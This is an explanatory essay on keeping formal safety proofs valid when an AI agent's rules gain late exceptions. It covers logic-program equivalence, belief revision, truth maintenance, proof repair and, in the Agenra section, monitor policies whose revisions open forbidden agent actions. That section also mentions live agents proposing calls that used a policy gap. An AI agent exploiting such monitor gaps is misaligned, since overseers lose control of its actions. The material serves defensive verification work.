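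Version 0 never derives leak(f), so deleting its rule for leak changes no stable model for any permitted input. An engineer tidying up could reasonably remove the rule as dead code. If the company then weakens the block for the auditor, the agent sends confidential files, but the program no longer derives leak(f), so "no leak" would even be provable. The programs with and without the rule were equivalent on permitted inputs but not strongly equivalent.

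*External Behavior of a Logic Program and Verification of Refactoring* (2023) describes ANTHEM-P2P, a proof assistant that can automatically verify that some rewritten programs behave the same way as the originals when people use them as intended. For programs without positive loops, the method relies on the same "if and only if" completion that shortened the proof for version 0.

Even strong equivalence covers only exceptions added as new rules. Slota and Leite compare a program consisting of the facts p and q with one consisting of the fact p and the rule "q if p". The two are strongly equivalent, but if an update makes p false, q should remain true in the first program and not in the second, where nothing else supports it. Version 3 instead added a condition to an existing rule. *On Strong Equivalence Notions in Logic Programming and Abstract Argumentation* (2026) shows, for a restricted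 class of programs, that two programs remain interchangeable under all such refinements only if they are identical apart from certain rules in loops. So if exceptions may add conditions to existing rules, engineers have almost no freedom to rewrite rules in advance.

### New facts and new rules

Much of the literature on nonmonotonic logic is about when old conclusions survive new information, but that information is usually a new fact rather than a new exception.

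Lifschitz (1993), in *Restricted Monotonicity*, treats a problem as one of a family of problems that differ in their assumptions about the domain. More assumptions leave fewer possible domains, so more conclusions should be true in all of them. A formalization has *restricted monotonicity* if adding assumptions of the chosen kind never removes conclusions of the chosen kind. *Handling Defeasibilities in Action Domains* applies the idea to reasoning about actions, with observations as the only permitted additions. The property fails there in general, because a new observation can defeat a conclusion drawn from a defeasible rule, so the paper looks for conditions under which it holds.

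The theorem for version 0 has this property for input facts, since it covers every permitted set of them. The conclusion send(menu) does not, because adding the fact confidential(menu) removes that conclusion. The company could change this by rewriting the sending rule as "send(f) if requested(f) and cleared(f)", where a person adds cleared(f) after looking at the file. New facts could then add sends but not remove them. But this protects conclusions only against kinds of facts that somebody anticipated when choosing the parameters.

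Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor studied more general principles in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990). Write "α |~ β" for "if α, then typically β". The two principles that matter here are:

- *Cautious monotony*: if α |~ β and α |~ γ, then α and β |~ γ. Learning something that we already expected removes no conclusions.
- *Rational monotony*: if α |~ γ, and α |~ not β does not hold, then α and β |~ γ. Learning something that we had no reason to expect to be false removes no conclusions.

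Cautious monotony sounds hard to violate, but stable models can violate it. Turner gives an example by Dix:

```
a  if  not b.
b  if  c and not a.
c  if  a.
```

The only stable model is {a, c}. The program already concludes c, but if we add c as a fact, {b, c} becomes a second stable model and a is no longer certain. Turner proved that this can't happen in order-consistent programs. So in version 0, if the rules already yield blocked(budget), entering it as a fact will change nothing.

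For version 0, rational monotony adds nothing to cautious monotony. Every set of input facts gives exactly one stable model. If a new fact is in that model, cautious monotony covers it. If it isn't, it is false under the closed-world assumption, so the condition for rational monotony fails.

Engelfriet, in *Monotonicity and Persistence in Preferential Logics*, asks which conclusions survive the addition of any formula. In logics that prefer some models to others, these conclusions are closely linked to the statements that remain true as we move to less preferred models. If we prefer models with as few leaks as possible, "the budget leaks" remains true when we add more leaks, but "no file leaks" does not. So a finding of harm survives new information that could overturn a finding of safety.

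**None of these principles covers a new exception, because an exception is a new rule.** In the notation above, a new fact goes to the left of "|~", but a new rule changes which statements of the form "α |~ β" hold. *Another perspective on Default Reasoning* shows how little the principles guarantee when a rule is added. Suppose we have two defaults, "files are typically harmless" and "files are typically in English", and prefer situations that violate fewer defaults. A harmful file is then typically in English, since that violates one default instead of two. The defaults also imply that files are typically either both harmless and in English or neither. If we add this statement as a third default, a harmful file violates two defaults whether or not it is in English, so we can no longer conclude that it is typically in English.

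An exception can also remove unrelated conclusions. *Toward Defeasible Machine Learning* (Madzime and Meyer, 2026) describes this *drowning problem* in rational closure, a standard way to work out what follows from a set of defaults. Once we say that penguins are birds that don't fly, rational closure may stop concluding that penguins have beaks. In a company's rules, an exception that lets auditors receive confidential files could cancel an unrelated default that the agent logs every file it sends.

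### Permissions that run out

In version 0, sending one file doesn't affect whether the agent may send another. Real permissions often have limits, such as one payment or five messages, and then we can no longer tell from the signs which way a change goes. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, study this for AI agents.

In one example task, an agent may delete objects A and B once each. The policy lists a permission for one deletion of B, followed by a permission for one deletion of A. For each call, the monitor uses the first permission that matches and still has capacity. It therefore allows the agent to delete A and then B.

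Now someone widens the first permission to cover either object. When the agent deletes A, the monitor uses up the first permission and none is left for B, so the legitimate workflow fails, even though the change seemed only to allow more. The agent can also now delete A twice, once under each permission, which the task forbids. Barth and Mitchell found the same effect in digital media licences in 2006.

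A better way of choosing which permission to use up doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose one permission covers a single use of A or B, and another covers a single use of A or C. If the agent first asks for A, the monitor has to use up one of them without knowing whether the agent will later ask for B or C. If it uses up the first, a later request for B fails, and if it uses up the second, a later request for C fails.

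Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues therefore compare whole sequences of calls. A revision *preserves clients* if the new policy admits every sequence that the old one admitted, given the same results from outside services. They establish this with a *simulation*, a relation between the usage counters of the old and new policies. The relation must include the starting counters, and whenever the old policy can charge a call, the new policy must be able to charge it too, with the resulting counters still in the relation. By induction, the new policy then admits every old sequence.

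Their main theorem is that some changes always admit a simulation: raising a quota, appending permissions at the end of the list, and swapping neighbouring permissions that never match the same call. The proof for quotas relies on every old permission having at least as much capacity left under the new policy as under the old. When the old policy charges permission j, the new policy charges either j or an earlier permission k. If it charges j, both counters change by the same amount. If it charges k, the old policy must already have exhausted k, or it would have charged k too. The new policy still had capacity left in k, so after the charge it has at least as much left as the old policy, which has none.

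The theorem assumes that:

- the task is new and the monitor handles one call at a time,
- the tools and the monitor's other settings stay the same,
- outside services, scanners and human reviewers give the same results under both policies.

A call that fails still uses up its permission. Lean checks the proofs and the certificates for individual revisions, but the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the tools has no proof.

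To test the checks, the researchers wrote 51 revisions, including all 24 orderings of a policy with four permissions. A separate program explored every admissible sequence and found that 21 revisions preserve all clients and 30 don't. The checks certified all 21 and none of the 30. Sixteen of the 21 consisted of the standard changes listed above, and the other five each needed their own simulation. Because the researchers chose the revisions themselves, the result doesn't show how often the checks would succeed on the changes companies actually make. The method can also fail to certify a revision that preserves all clients.

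One of the changes they tested outside this set was a real one from the AI app builder Dyad, which had raised its free-message quota from five to ten. The checker certified the increase. However, Dyad refunds the quota when a message fails and resets it after a while. The formal model omits both, so the result covers only successful messages within one period.

### Why keeping workflows and preventing harm are separate

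A smaller comparison from *Agenra* uses the deletion task and six workflows that the policy must support:

| Revision | Workflows kept | Certified as preserving | Forbidden sequence possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 6 of 6 | yes | no |
| Widen the first permission from B to A or B | 4 of 6 | no | yes |
| Append another permission for A | 6 of 6 | yes | yes |
| Remove the permission for A | 1 of 6 | no | no |
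| Raise the quota for B | 6 of 6 | yes | yes |
| Widen the last permission from A to A or C | 6 of 6 | yes | yes |
| Append a permission for C | 6 of 6 | yes | yes |
| Reverse the order of separate permissions | 6 of 6 | yes | no |

Four changes keep every workflow but allow something forbidden. Removing a permission allows nothing forbidden but breaks five workflows. The widened first permission would also have passed two simpler tests, because the policy still allows each deletion on its own and deleting B and then A still works.

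Let Old and New be the sets of runs that the two policies admit, and let Bad be the set of harmful runs. Preserving workflows means that Old is contained in New. Safety means that New and Bad have no run in common. If the old policy was safe, the new one is also safe when New is contained in Old, which is the opposite inclusion. A revision therefore keeps both properties without a new proof only if Old and New are the same set. Version 2 only removes runs, so it inherits safety but may break delivery. Version 1 kept the same runs but enlarged Bad, so neither inclusion could establish that it was safe.

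Checking that workflows are preserved also takes less time than searching for forbidden sends. In another task from *Agenra*, an agent may send the public part of a private report to one person, once. Raising the sending quota from one to two preserves every workflow but allows a second send. The preservation checks typically took about a tenth of a second. The search for forbidden sends covered all event sequences up to a fixed length, and it took 0.8 seconds with a limit of six events and 154 seconds with a limit of eight.

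The same task also produced late exceptions. The original policy allowed the agent to send any public text to the recipient, whether or not it came from the report. In trials with live agents, the researchers recorded five proposed calls that relied on this gap, though none came from a deliberate attack on it. They added a rule that the text must come from the tool that extracts the report's public fields. That rule still let through an attacker's text if the agent first passed it through the same tool, so they added a second rule restricting where the tool's input could come from. Both rules only reject calls, so neither could make a forbidden send possible. This did not guarantee that the agent could still do its job, so the researchers separately checked that all six legitimate orders of steps still worked.

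## What does belief revision theory say about an exception that contradicts the rules?

So far the company has known how it wanted to change its rules, and the question was which proofs would survive. But a discovery often contradicts something that follows from several rules and facts together, without showing which of them is wrong. Belief revision theory studies what to give up in that situation. Its standard version, AGM theory, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, whose *On the logic of theory change* (1985) set out its main construction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the theory grew partly out of earlier work by Alchourrón and Makinson on changes in legal codes, which is close to the company's problem.

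AGM theory represents someone's beliefs as a set of sentences K that contains everything that follows from it. Logicians call this a *belief set* and write K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of A. Nobody holds infinitely many beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as what a person is committed to believing. For a company that relies on proofs, K contains every theorem derivable from its premises.

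There are three ways to change K:

- *Expansion*, K + p, adds p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p along with enough other sentences that p no longer follows.
- *Revision*, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

The *Levi identity* defines revision through the other two: K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. We first stop believing "not p" and then add p. AGM theory requires revision to satisfy eight postulates:

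| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result contains all its consequences. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The result contains the new information. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | Nothing enters except p and what follows from p and K. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p doesn't contradict K, nothing goes. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | Only an impossible p can make the result inconsistent. |
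| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the new information makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p & q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Revising by "p and q" yields nothing beyond revising by p and then adding q. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p & q) | If q doesn't contradict K ∗ p, revising by "p and q" also yields nothing less. |

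### When every old theorem survives

Aravanis (2025) points out in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* that revision is the same as expansion if the new information is consistent with K. Every old theorem therefore remains a theorem. For example, if the company learns that file 12 is in French, it keeps everything it has proved.

Let K be everything that follows from the completed version 0, with "if and only if" in each line, and let the new information be the password rule, "leak(f) if send(f) and credential(f)". The rule doesn't contradict K. Since "no leak" is in K, adding the rule just implies that the agent never sends a file with a password. It follows that no requested file without a confidential label contains a password. K still contains "no leak", and it now also contains a false statement about the company's files.

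The contradiction appears only when we add the facts about the setup notes: someone requested them, they contain a password, and they have no label. In version 1 the theorem failed earlier because we completed the rules from scratch, which dropped the old "only if" half of the definition of leak. AGM revision keeps that half until something contradicts it. A company that records a new kind of harm but not the case that revealed it could therefore keep its conclusion without noticing a problem.

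### The case of file 7

Suppose the company believes two things:

- R: Every unmarked file is harmless to send.
- U: File 7 is unmarked.

Together these imply H, that file 7 is harmless. Then someone opens file 7 and finds customers' home addresses, so the new information is "not H". By the Levi identity, the company must first contract by H, and it can do this in three ways:

- Give up R, and accept that some unmarked files are harmful.
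- Give up U. R and "not H" then imply that file 7 has a mark after all, which somebody must have overlooked.
- Give up both.

The company could also reject the report. Success forbids this, but other theories allow it. In Makinson's *screened revision*, for example, some core beliefs are immune to revision, and one rejects any information that contradicts them. If the company made R a core belief, no report of a harmful unmarked file could ever count against R.

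AGM theory describes the possible choices with *partial meet contraction*. Take all the largest subsets of K that don't imply H. These are the *remainders*, and K ⊥ H is the set of them. A *selection function* γ picks the best remainders, and the result is whatever they have in common:

> K ÷ H = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ H)

An operation is a partial meet contraction exactly when it satisfies the six basic postulates for contraction. Five of these resemble the postulates above, and the sixth, recovery, comes up below. But the postulates don't determine which remainders are best.

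The choice matters more than it seems from the three options, because K contains many sentences that nobody wrote down. One is R′, "every unmarked file except file 7 is harmless". R′ follows from R and is consistent with U and "not H", so the company can keep it. Most engineers would probably expect this result.

K also contains D, the sentence "if every other unmarked file is harmless, then so is file 7", simply because it contains H. Together with "not H", D implies that some other unmarked file is harmful. No remainder contains both R′ and D, because together they imply H, but every remainder contains one of them. If γ picks only remainders with R′, the company concludes that file 7 is the only exception. If it picks only remainders with D, the company concludes that there are more. If it picks some of each, the company leaves open whether there are more, which seems right after finding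 one bad file. Some revisions of each kind satisfy all eight postulates.

**When an exception contradicts the old theory, logic alone doesn't determine which theorems are lost.** The postulates permit a revision that responds to any contradiction by keeping only the new information and its consequences. Under such a revision, finding one harmful file would also make the company discard everything it believed about, say, its payment system.

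To guide the choice, Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by *epistemic entrenchment*, or how useful they are in inquiry or deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. A natural law, for example, should generally be kept over a single factual statement because the law explains more. Applied mechanically to file 7, that advice would keep the general rule R and give up U, although anyone can check whether the file has a mark. But a company's rule about harm is more like a guess than a natural law, so a factual statement should usually rank above it. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, note that the theory requires such preferences but gives little guidance on how to get them from users, data or experts.

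### Revising only what people wrote down

In practice, the company wrote down R, got U from the file system, and never thought about R′ or D. A *belief base* is a set of sentences containing only the beliefs that people hold independently, so it need not contain all their consequences. A belief that merely follows from them is lost when the beliefs supporting it are removed. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed much of the theory of revising such bases.

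The base {R, U} has two remainders, {R} and {U}. If the company trusts U, it drops R. R′ isn't in the base, so the company loses it too and no longer has any reason to think file 8 is harmless. With a belief set, the company could have kept R′, but with a base, somebody has to write R′ and add it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an operation called *replacement*, which swaps one sentence for another. Replacing R with R′ is essentially what a programmer does when adding an "unless" to a rule.

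*Kernel contraction* handles the same problem by breaking every proof of H. A kernel for H is a set of base beliefs that implies H but would no longer do so if any one of them were removed. The contraction must remove at least one belief from every kernel. Here the only kernel is {R, U}. If the base also contained "every public file is harmless" and "file 7 is public", those two beliefs would form a second kernel, and dropping R alone would leave a valid proof of H, which is false.

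Two bases with the same consequences can also change in different ways when the same new information is added. In an example from the encyclopedia, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy (p) and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it (q). Abe's base is {p, q}, and Bob's is {p, p if and only if q}. When both learn that p is false, Abe still expects Ms. Smith to vote for the subsidy, while Bob now expects her not to. So to predict how a rule base will change after an exception, we need to know which statements people entered separately, not just which theorems follow from them.

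### Should a withdrawn guarantee come back?

The most disputed AGM postulate is *recovery*, which says that removing p and then adding it back restores everything:

> K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

Recovery seems right for someone who loses and then regains the belief that there is a dollar in their pocket. But suppose a reader believes a book that says Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any child. If a reliable source later says that she had a child, recovery brings back the belief in both the son and the daughter, though the only evidence for either was the novel.

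In another counterexample, someone believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. When they give up the belief that he is a criminal, they must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Later they learn that he is a shoplifter, which implies that he is a criminal, so by recovery they must again believe that he is a mass murderer.

For file 7, recovery requires the company to keep the sentence "if file 7 is harmless, then every unmarked file is harmless" after it removes H. If a second inspection then shows that the addresses were invented test data, R returns in full. This is reasonable if the alarm was a simple mistake, but much less so if the alarm made the company realise that nobody had ever checked the unmarked files, since one harmless file is weak evidence that the others are harmless.

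*Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* defends the postulate against such counterexamples but grants that part of their insight is worth keeping. It is also hard to drop recovery and keep the rest of the theory. A natural substitute, *core-retainment*, lets us remove a sentence only if it contributes in some way to implying p, but for belief sets this implies recovery anyway. *Severe withdrawal* avoids recovery but has a stranger consequence. Given any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, at least one can't be given up without giving up the other. A scholar might be unable to stop believing that her car is outside without also giving up her belief that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*.

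Belief bases avoid recovery more easily. Hansson showed that partial meet contraction on a base satisfies *relevance* instead, which also prevents needless losses. If the company drops R and later adds H, its base is {U, H}, and R stays out until someone restores it. This is probably the better default for a safety guarantee, because the guarantee can't return unless someone decides it should.

### Discovered exceptions and enacted ones

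AGM theory assumes that the world stays the same while we learn more about it. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that the AGM postulates need drastic changes when the world itself changes, a case they called *update*.

Suppose we know that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If we learn that the item is a book, we conclude by revision that there is no magazine. If we learn instead that someone has since put a book on the table, we need an update, and we shouldn't conclude anything about the magazine.

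The best-known method of update, by Marianne Winslett, gives this result. As Slota and Leite (2013) describe it in *The Rise and Fall of Semantic Rule Updates Based on SE-Models*, the method takes each situation that the old beliefs allow, finds the situations that differ from it as little as possible while making the new information true, and then pools the results.

1. The old beliefs allow two situations: only a book, or only a magazine.
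2. In the first, there is already a book, so nothing changes.
3. In the second, the smallest change is to add a book and leave the magazine there.
4. The updated beliefs therefore allow a book alone or a book with a magazine.

Revision would simply have deleted the magazine situation in step 1.

Vacuity, the rule that old theorems survive consistent new information, holds for revision, but the example also shows that it fails for update. "There is a book" was consistent with the old beliefs, yet "not both" no longer follows after the update. A company that proves something about today's files can't assume it will still be true after an ordinary change, even one that doesn't contradict anything the company believed.

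The difference also determines what a new exception means for files the agent has already sent. Katsuno and Mendelzon suggested attaching a time to each sentence, so that "file 7 is harmless in March" and "file 7 is harmless in June" are different beliefs. Suppose the agent has been sending files since January:

| What happens | Which earlier sends were harmful? |
| --- | --- |
| In June, someone finds home addresses that were always in file 7. | All sends of file 7. |
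| In June, someone finds home addresses that a colleague added on 10 May. | Sends of file 7 after 10 May. |
| On 1 June, the company decides that floor plans are now secret. | None. |

In the first case, the old approvals were wrong when the agent gave them, even though it followed its rules, so the company has to find out who received the file. In the third case, the approvals were correct, and the company only needs to change what happens from June onward. In the second case, the world changed and the change was discovered late, so the discovery date is the wrong one to use when searching the log.

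Laws can complicate this because a legislature can make a rule apply to the past. In 2010, Governatori and Rotolo added explicit times to their model of legal change, partly to handle such retroactive rules. If a new law covered floor plans sent since January, the ones sent in March would have complied with the rules in force then but would count as violations now.

Katsuno and Mendelzon's eight postulates for update are also disputed. Friedman and Halpern argue in *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) that this notion of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

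### When a second exception follows the first

There is rarely only one exception, and the AGM postulates do little to constrain sequences of revisions. We can see why from the link between revision and nonmonotonic inference. Fix a belief set K, and write "α |~ β" when β is in K ∗ α. This relation is of the kind discussed in the previous section, "if α, then typically β", and Subexpansion becomes rational monotony. Adding to α can remove a conclusion because we are then revising the same K by a different sentence.

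K therefore comes with many conditional beliefs about what one would conclude after learning something else. The AGM postulates restrict the beliefs in K ∗ α, but they hardly restrict which conditional beliefs come with it. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, showed that this permits improper responses to sequences of observations, and they added four postulates:

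- DP1: If q implies p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. A later, more specific report makes the earlier one redundant.
- DP2: If q implies "not p", then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. A later report that contradicts the earlier one cancels it.
- DP3: If p is in K ∗ q, then p is in (K ∗ p) ∗ q.
- DP4: If "not p" isn't in K ∗ q, then it isn't in (K ∗ p) ∗ q.

DP2 is the controversial one, as a variation on file 7 shows. Suppose file 9 is also unmarked, so the company believes that both files are harmless. A reviewer reports in a single sentence that neither is harmless, then later corrects the report to say that file 9 is harmless after all. The correction contradicts the first report, so by DP2 the result is the same as if the company had received only the correction. The company originally believed that file 9 was harmless, so the correction alone would have changed nothing. The company therefore returns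 to all its original beliefs, including that file 7 is harmless.

If the reviewer had instead filed two separate reports, first on file 7 and then on file 9, the correction would have cancelled only the second, provided that the first hadn't already led the company to believe that file 9 was harmful. Recording each exception separately is therefore safer under these postulates. The order of reports also matters because of the Success postulate. If a security reviewer calls a file harmful and its owner calls it harmless, the company ends up believing whichever report it processes last, regardless of who is more reliable.

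More than two decades later, Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019), in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, wrote that iterated revision still had no fully satisfactory solution within the classical AGM approach. They also proved that Darwiche and Pearl's postulates conflict, in a strong sense, with Rohit Parikh's principle that a revision should leave unrelated beliefs alone, although a company would presumably want both.

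### Why written rules need a different theory

AGM theory assumes ordinary logical consequence, which a rule base with default negation doesn't follow. In *On Properties of Update Sequences Based on Causal Rejection*, Eiter, Fink and colleagues adapted belief revision postulates to sequences of logic programs in which each program updates the ones before it. Of the eight AGM postulates for revision, four hold, two of them only when the vocabulary is finite. The half of Vacuity that preserves old conclusions fails, and so do Consistency, Extensionality and Subexpansion. Of Darwiche and Pearl's four postulates, only DP4 holds.

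The rule "blocked(f) if send(f)" from the previous section reproduces one of these failures. Adding it to version 0 violates Consistency, because the rule is consistent by itself but can leave version 0 without a stable model.

The approach that Eiter and colleagues study follows the principle of *causal rejection*: we set aside an old rule only when a newer rule directly contradicts it and both rules apply. To use it on file 7, write R as a rule and then add an update:

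```
harmless(f)      if  unmarked(f).
not harmless(7).
```

The first line stands for a separate rule for each file. The update contradicts only the rule for file 7, so every other unmarked file remains harmless. We get the effect of R′ without writing R′ or using a selection function. The old rule also doesn't need an "unless" clause in advance, whereas version 2 could block password files only because the sending rule already contained "not blocked(f)".

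Causal rejection depends on the syntax of the rules, and many researchers would have preferred a method that depends only on their meaning. Slota and Leite tried to build one by adapting Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates to logic programs. They represented each program by its *SE-models*, which are pairs of interpretations. Two programs have the same SE-models exactly when they are strongly equivalent.

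They found that no such method can work properly. The problem comes from the two programs in the previous section, {p, q} and {p, q if p}. Let p mean "file 7 is unmarked" and q mean "file 7 is harmless". In the first program, someone has checked the file separately, while in the second, q depends on the file being unmarked. Abe and Bob differed in the same way. So when p becomes false, q should survive only in the first program. But the programs have the same SE-models, so a method that uses only SE-models must give both the same result.

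In their later work, Slota and Leite treat each rule separately. They represent a rule by the set of interpretations that satisfy it (using a variant called *RE-models*), and a program by the collection of these sets. A rule excludes every interpretation outside its set. When a newer rule conflicts with an older one, they add interpretations to the older rule's set as exceptions, so that the older rule excludes less.

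For example, suppose the fact "send(menu)" meets the update "not send(menu) if external and holiday". The original fact can turn into two rules:

```
send(menu)  if  not external.
send(menu)  if  not holiday.
```

The agent now sends the menu unless the recipient is external and it is a holiday. No single rule expresses this result, so Slota and Leite allow an update to replace one rule with several.

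This method can also *condense* a sequence of updates into a single program. For two of the main forms of causal rejection, the condensed program has the same stable models as the sequence, as long as no rule has the same atom in both its head and its body. Anyone who wants to know what the agent may do can then prove theorems about one current program instead of working through every update since version 0.

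The restriction on repeated atoms matters. For example, three successive updates could be "send(7)", then "not send(7)", then "send(7) if send(7)". The last is a tautology, so it shouldn't change anything, but under one of the two forms of causal rejection, it can restore the permission that the second update removed. If we suppose that the agent sends file 7, the tautology applies and rejects the ban, and the original permission then supports sending the file. Slota and Leite's operators don't have this problem.

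However, Eiter and colleagues point out that condensing the updates into a single program in the original language loses their history. Their own approach keeps that information by adding atoms that mark which rules have been rejected. They also found that combining the first two programs and then applying the third doesn't always give the same result as applying all three in sequence. AGM theory has a similar gap, since a revised belief set doesn't record that a revision took place. Camargo (2026) explains in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that the set can contain the news p but not the statement that someone reported p.

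### How hard the calculation is

Even with the preferences settled, computing the result can take too long. Almeida and Casals report that AGM revision is co-NP-complete in the worst case, which makes it as hard as confirming that a formula is true under every combination of truth values. A single counterexample is quick to check, but every known method for confirming that none exists needs an exponential search for some formulas.

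Winslett's update is generally harder. Deciding whether a statement follows from the updated beliefs is Π₂ᵖ-complete, one level above co-NP in the polynomial hierarchy. This holds even when the old beliefs are just a list of facts and the question is whether one of them survives. If the old beliefs, the update and the question all consist of Horn sentences, the problem is only co-NP-complete.

For rule updates, Eiter and colleagues found that requiring the fewest possible rejected rules also raises the computational difficulty by one level. Causal rejection without that requirement takes less computation, but it may set aside more rules than necessary. Programmers had built working systems before AGM theory, including *truth maintenance systems*, which record the reasons for each belief. According to Almeida and Casals, these early systems were practical but lacked a general theory of when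 their results were rational.

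## How is a proof repaired after the rules change, and what does that cost?

When an exception turns up, someone has to work out which theorems relied on the false statement. They can reread the proofs if there are only three rules, but a company with hundreds needs a record of what depends on what. Truth maintenance systems keep such records.

### Finding what an exception touches

Jon Doyle published an influential design for a truth maintenance system in 1979. A separate program draws the conclusions, and the system stores a *justification* for each one. This consists of the conclusion, an *in-list* of statements the system must accept for the justification to hold, and an *out-list* of statements it must not accept. In version 0 of the file-sending rules, the justification for send(menu) has requested(menu) in its in-list and blocked(menu) in its out-list. If someone labels the menu confidential,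 the system starts to accept blocked(menu), so send(menu) loses its only justification. The system withdraws send(menu) and whatever depended on it, and leaves everything else unchanged.

When a contradiction appears, the system traces the justifications back to the assumptions behind it and withdraws one of them. It holds only one set of beliefs at a time, so it has to drop an assumption and recompute to determine what would follow without it.

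The design that de Kleer (1986) presented in *An Assumption-Based TMS* avoids this by storing, with every statement, the sets of assumptions that support it. Each such set is an *environment*. A statement's *label* is a collection of environments that meets four conditions:

- The statement follows from every environment in the label.
- No environment in the label leads to a contradiction.
- Every consistent environment from which the statement follows contains one that is in the label.
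- No environment in the label contains another.

In version 0, "no leak" depends on three assumptions:

- L: leak(f) *only* if send(f) and confidential(f). (The list of rules for leak is complete.)
- S: send(f) *only* if requested(f) and not blocked(f). (The list of rules for send is complete.)
- B: blocked(f) if confidential(f).

Steps 2, 3 and 4 of the five-step proof use L, S and B respectively. All three are necessary. Without L, a file could leak in some other way. Without S, the agent could send a blocked file, and without B, nothing would block a confidential one. The label of "no leak" is therefore {{L, S, B}}. The company wrote only B, while L and S are "only if" halves that came from the closed-world assumption.

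The log shows that the agent sent the setup notes, which contain a password but are not marked confidential. They leaked under the new rule in version 1, but L requires a leaked file to be confidential. L therefore contradicts the new rule and the recorded facts, so the system deletes every environment that contains L. That leaves the label of "no leak" empty. The label of "the agent never sends a confidential file" is {{S, B}}, which does not include L, so that statement still holds and nobody needs to recheck it.

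Version 2 blocks files with passwords. Its proof replaces L with a longer assumption and adds the new blocking rule:

- L₂: leak(f) only if send(f) and either confidential(f) or credential(f).
- C: blocked(f) if credential(f).

The new label is {{L₂, S, B, C}}.

Labels also show how much a second safeguard helps. Suppose that in version 0 the company's mail server had independently refused to let confidential files out. Call this assumption M. The label of "no leak" would then have been {{L, S, B}, {L, M}}. If the company later weakened B for the auditor, the second environment would still support the theorem (though the auditor wouldn't get the files). But the password discovery would have deleted both environments, because both contain L. **A second safeguard can make up for a failure of the first, but not for a mistake in the definition of harm that both rely on.**

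The labels can get large. If a theorem needs ten conditions and each has two independent supports, its label contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 environments. *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems* (Provan, 1988) analyses the problem of generating these labels.

A more serious limitation is that the system can only trace assumptions that somebody has entered. In an ordinary rule base, L is implicit, and if nobody writes it down, the system cannot connect the password to "no leak".

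### Running the check again

For a small, finite rule base, checking everything again may be easier than doing the bookkeeping. No rule in versions 0 to 3 mentions more than one file, so an automatic solver only has to consider one file at a time. Even version 3 has only 16 combinations of inputs. The rules in *VEPA* describe an action by eight fields. If each field had ten possible values, there would be 100 million combinations, still few enough for a computer to check.

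The solver doesn't need a description of what changed. It either proves that no combination leaks or returns one that does. For version 1, it would return a requested file with a password and no label, so the company would know what to fix.

This takes a lot of computation when the rules limit how often the agent may do something, because the solver then has to search sequences of actions, as in the *Agenra* experiments. When the inputs have no fixed bound, or the theorem concerns the agent's actual code, an automatic search may never finish. People then usually write the proof themselves in a *proof assistant* such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), and an exception can break a proof that took years to write.

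### Using the change to repair the proof

*Proof Repair* (Ringer, 2021) cites a 1977 critique of verification, which argued that proving a program correct again after a change could be as hard as the first proof. Ringer attributes this to proof tools that don't use information about how a system has changed. When a change breaks a proof, traditional automation searches for a new one from scratch. A proof repair tool compares the old and new versions (*differencing*) and uses the difference to rewrite the old proof (*transformation*). Ringer's tools for Coq do both on *proof terms*, the low-level objects that Coq stores for each proof. In case studies on real proof developments, the tools saved proof engineers work.

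The step from version 0 to version 2 shows the idea on a small scale. Differencing finds two changes: a new alternative, credential(f), in the condition for leak, and a new blocking rule that is the same as the old one with "credential" in place of "confidential". This suggests the following repair:

1. Split step 2 of the old proof into two cases, since a leaked file is now either confidential or contains a password.
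2. In the first case, keep steps 3 to 5 as they are.
3. In the second case, copy steps 3 to 5 and replace "confidential" with "credential" throughout.

For version 1, differencing finds the new alternative but no matching blocking rule. No transformation can help there, because the theorem is false.

One of Ringer's methods transfers proofs between *equivalent* types, such as two ways of storing the same information. A late exception usually does not preserve equivalence. L and L₂, for example, differ on the setup notes, so they are not equivalent.

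### What maintenance has cost for seL4

The best long-term record of how much work proof repair takes comes from seL4, a *microkernel* (the small core of an operating system) with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that the team spent about 2.2 person-years developing the kernel and 20.5 on the proof, including 9 on general tools and frameworks.

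They also give figures for later changes:

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Effort to re-verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small local optimisation | About a day's work | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | A day's work | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year (17% of the original proof effort) |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of existing prototype code modified, another 37% added | 1.5–2 person-years (32% of the effort up to then) |

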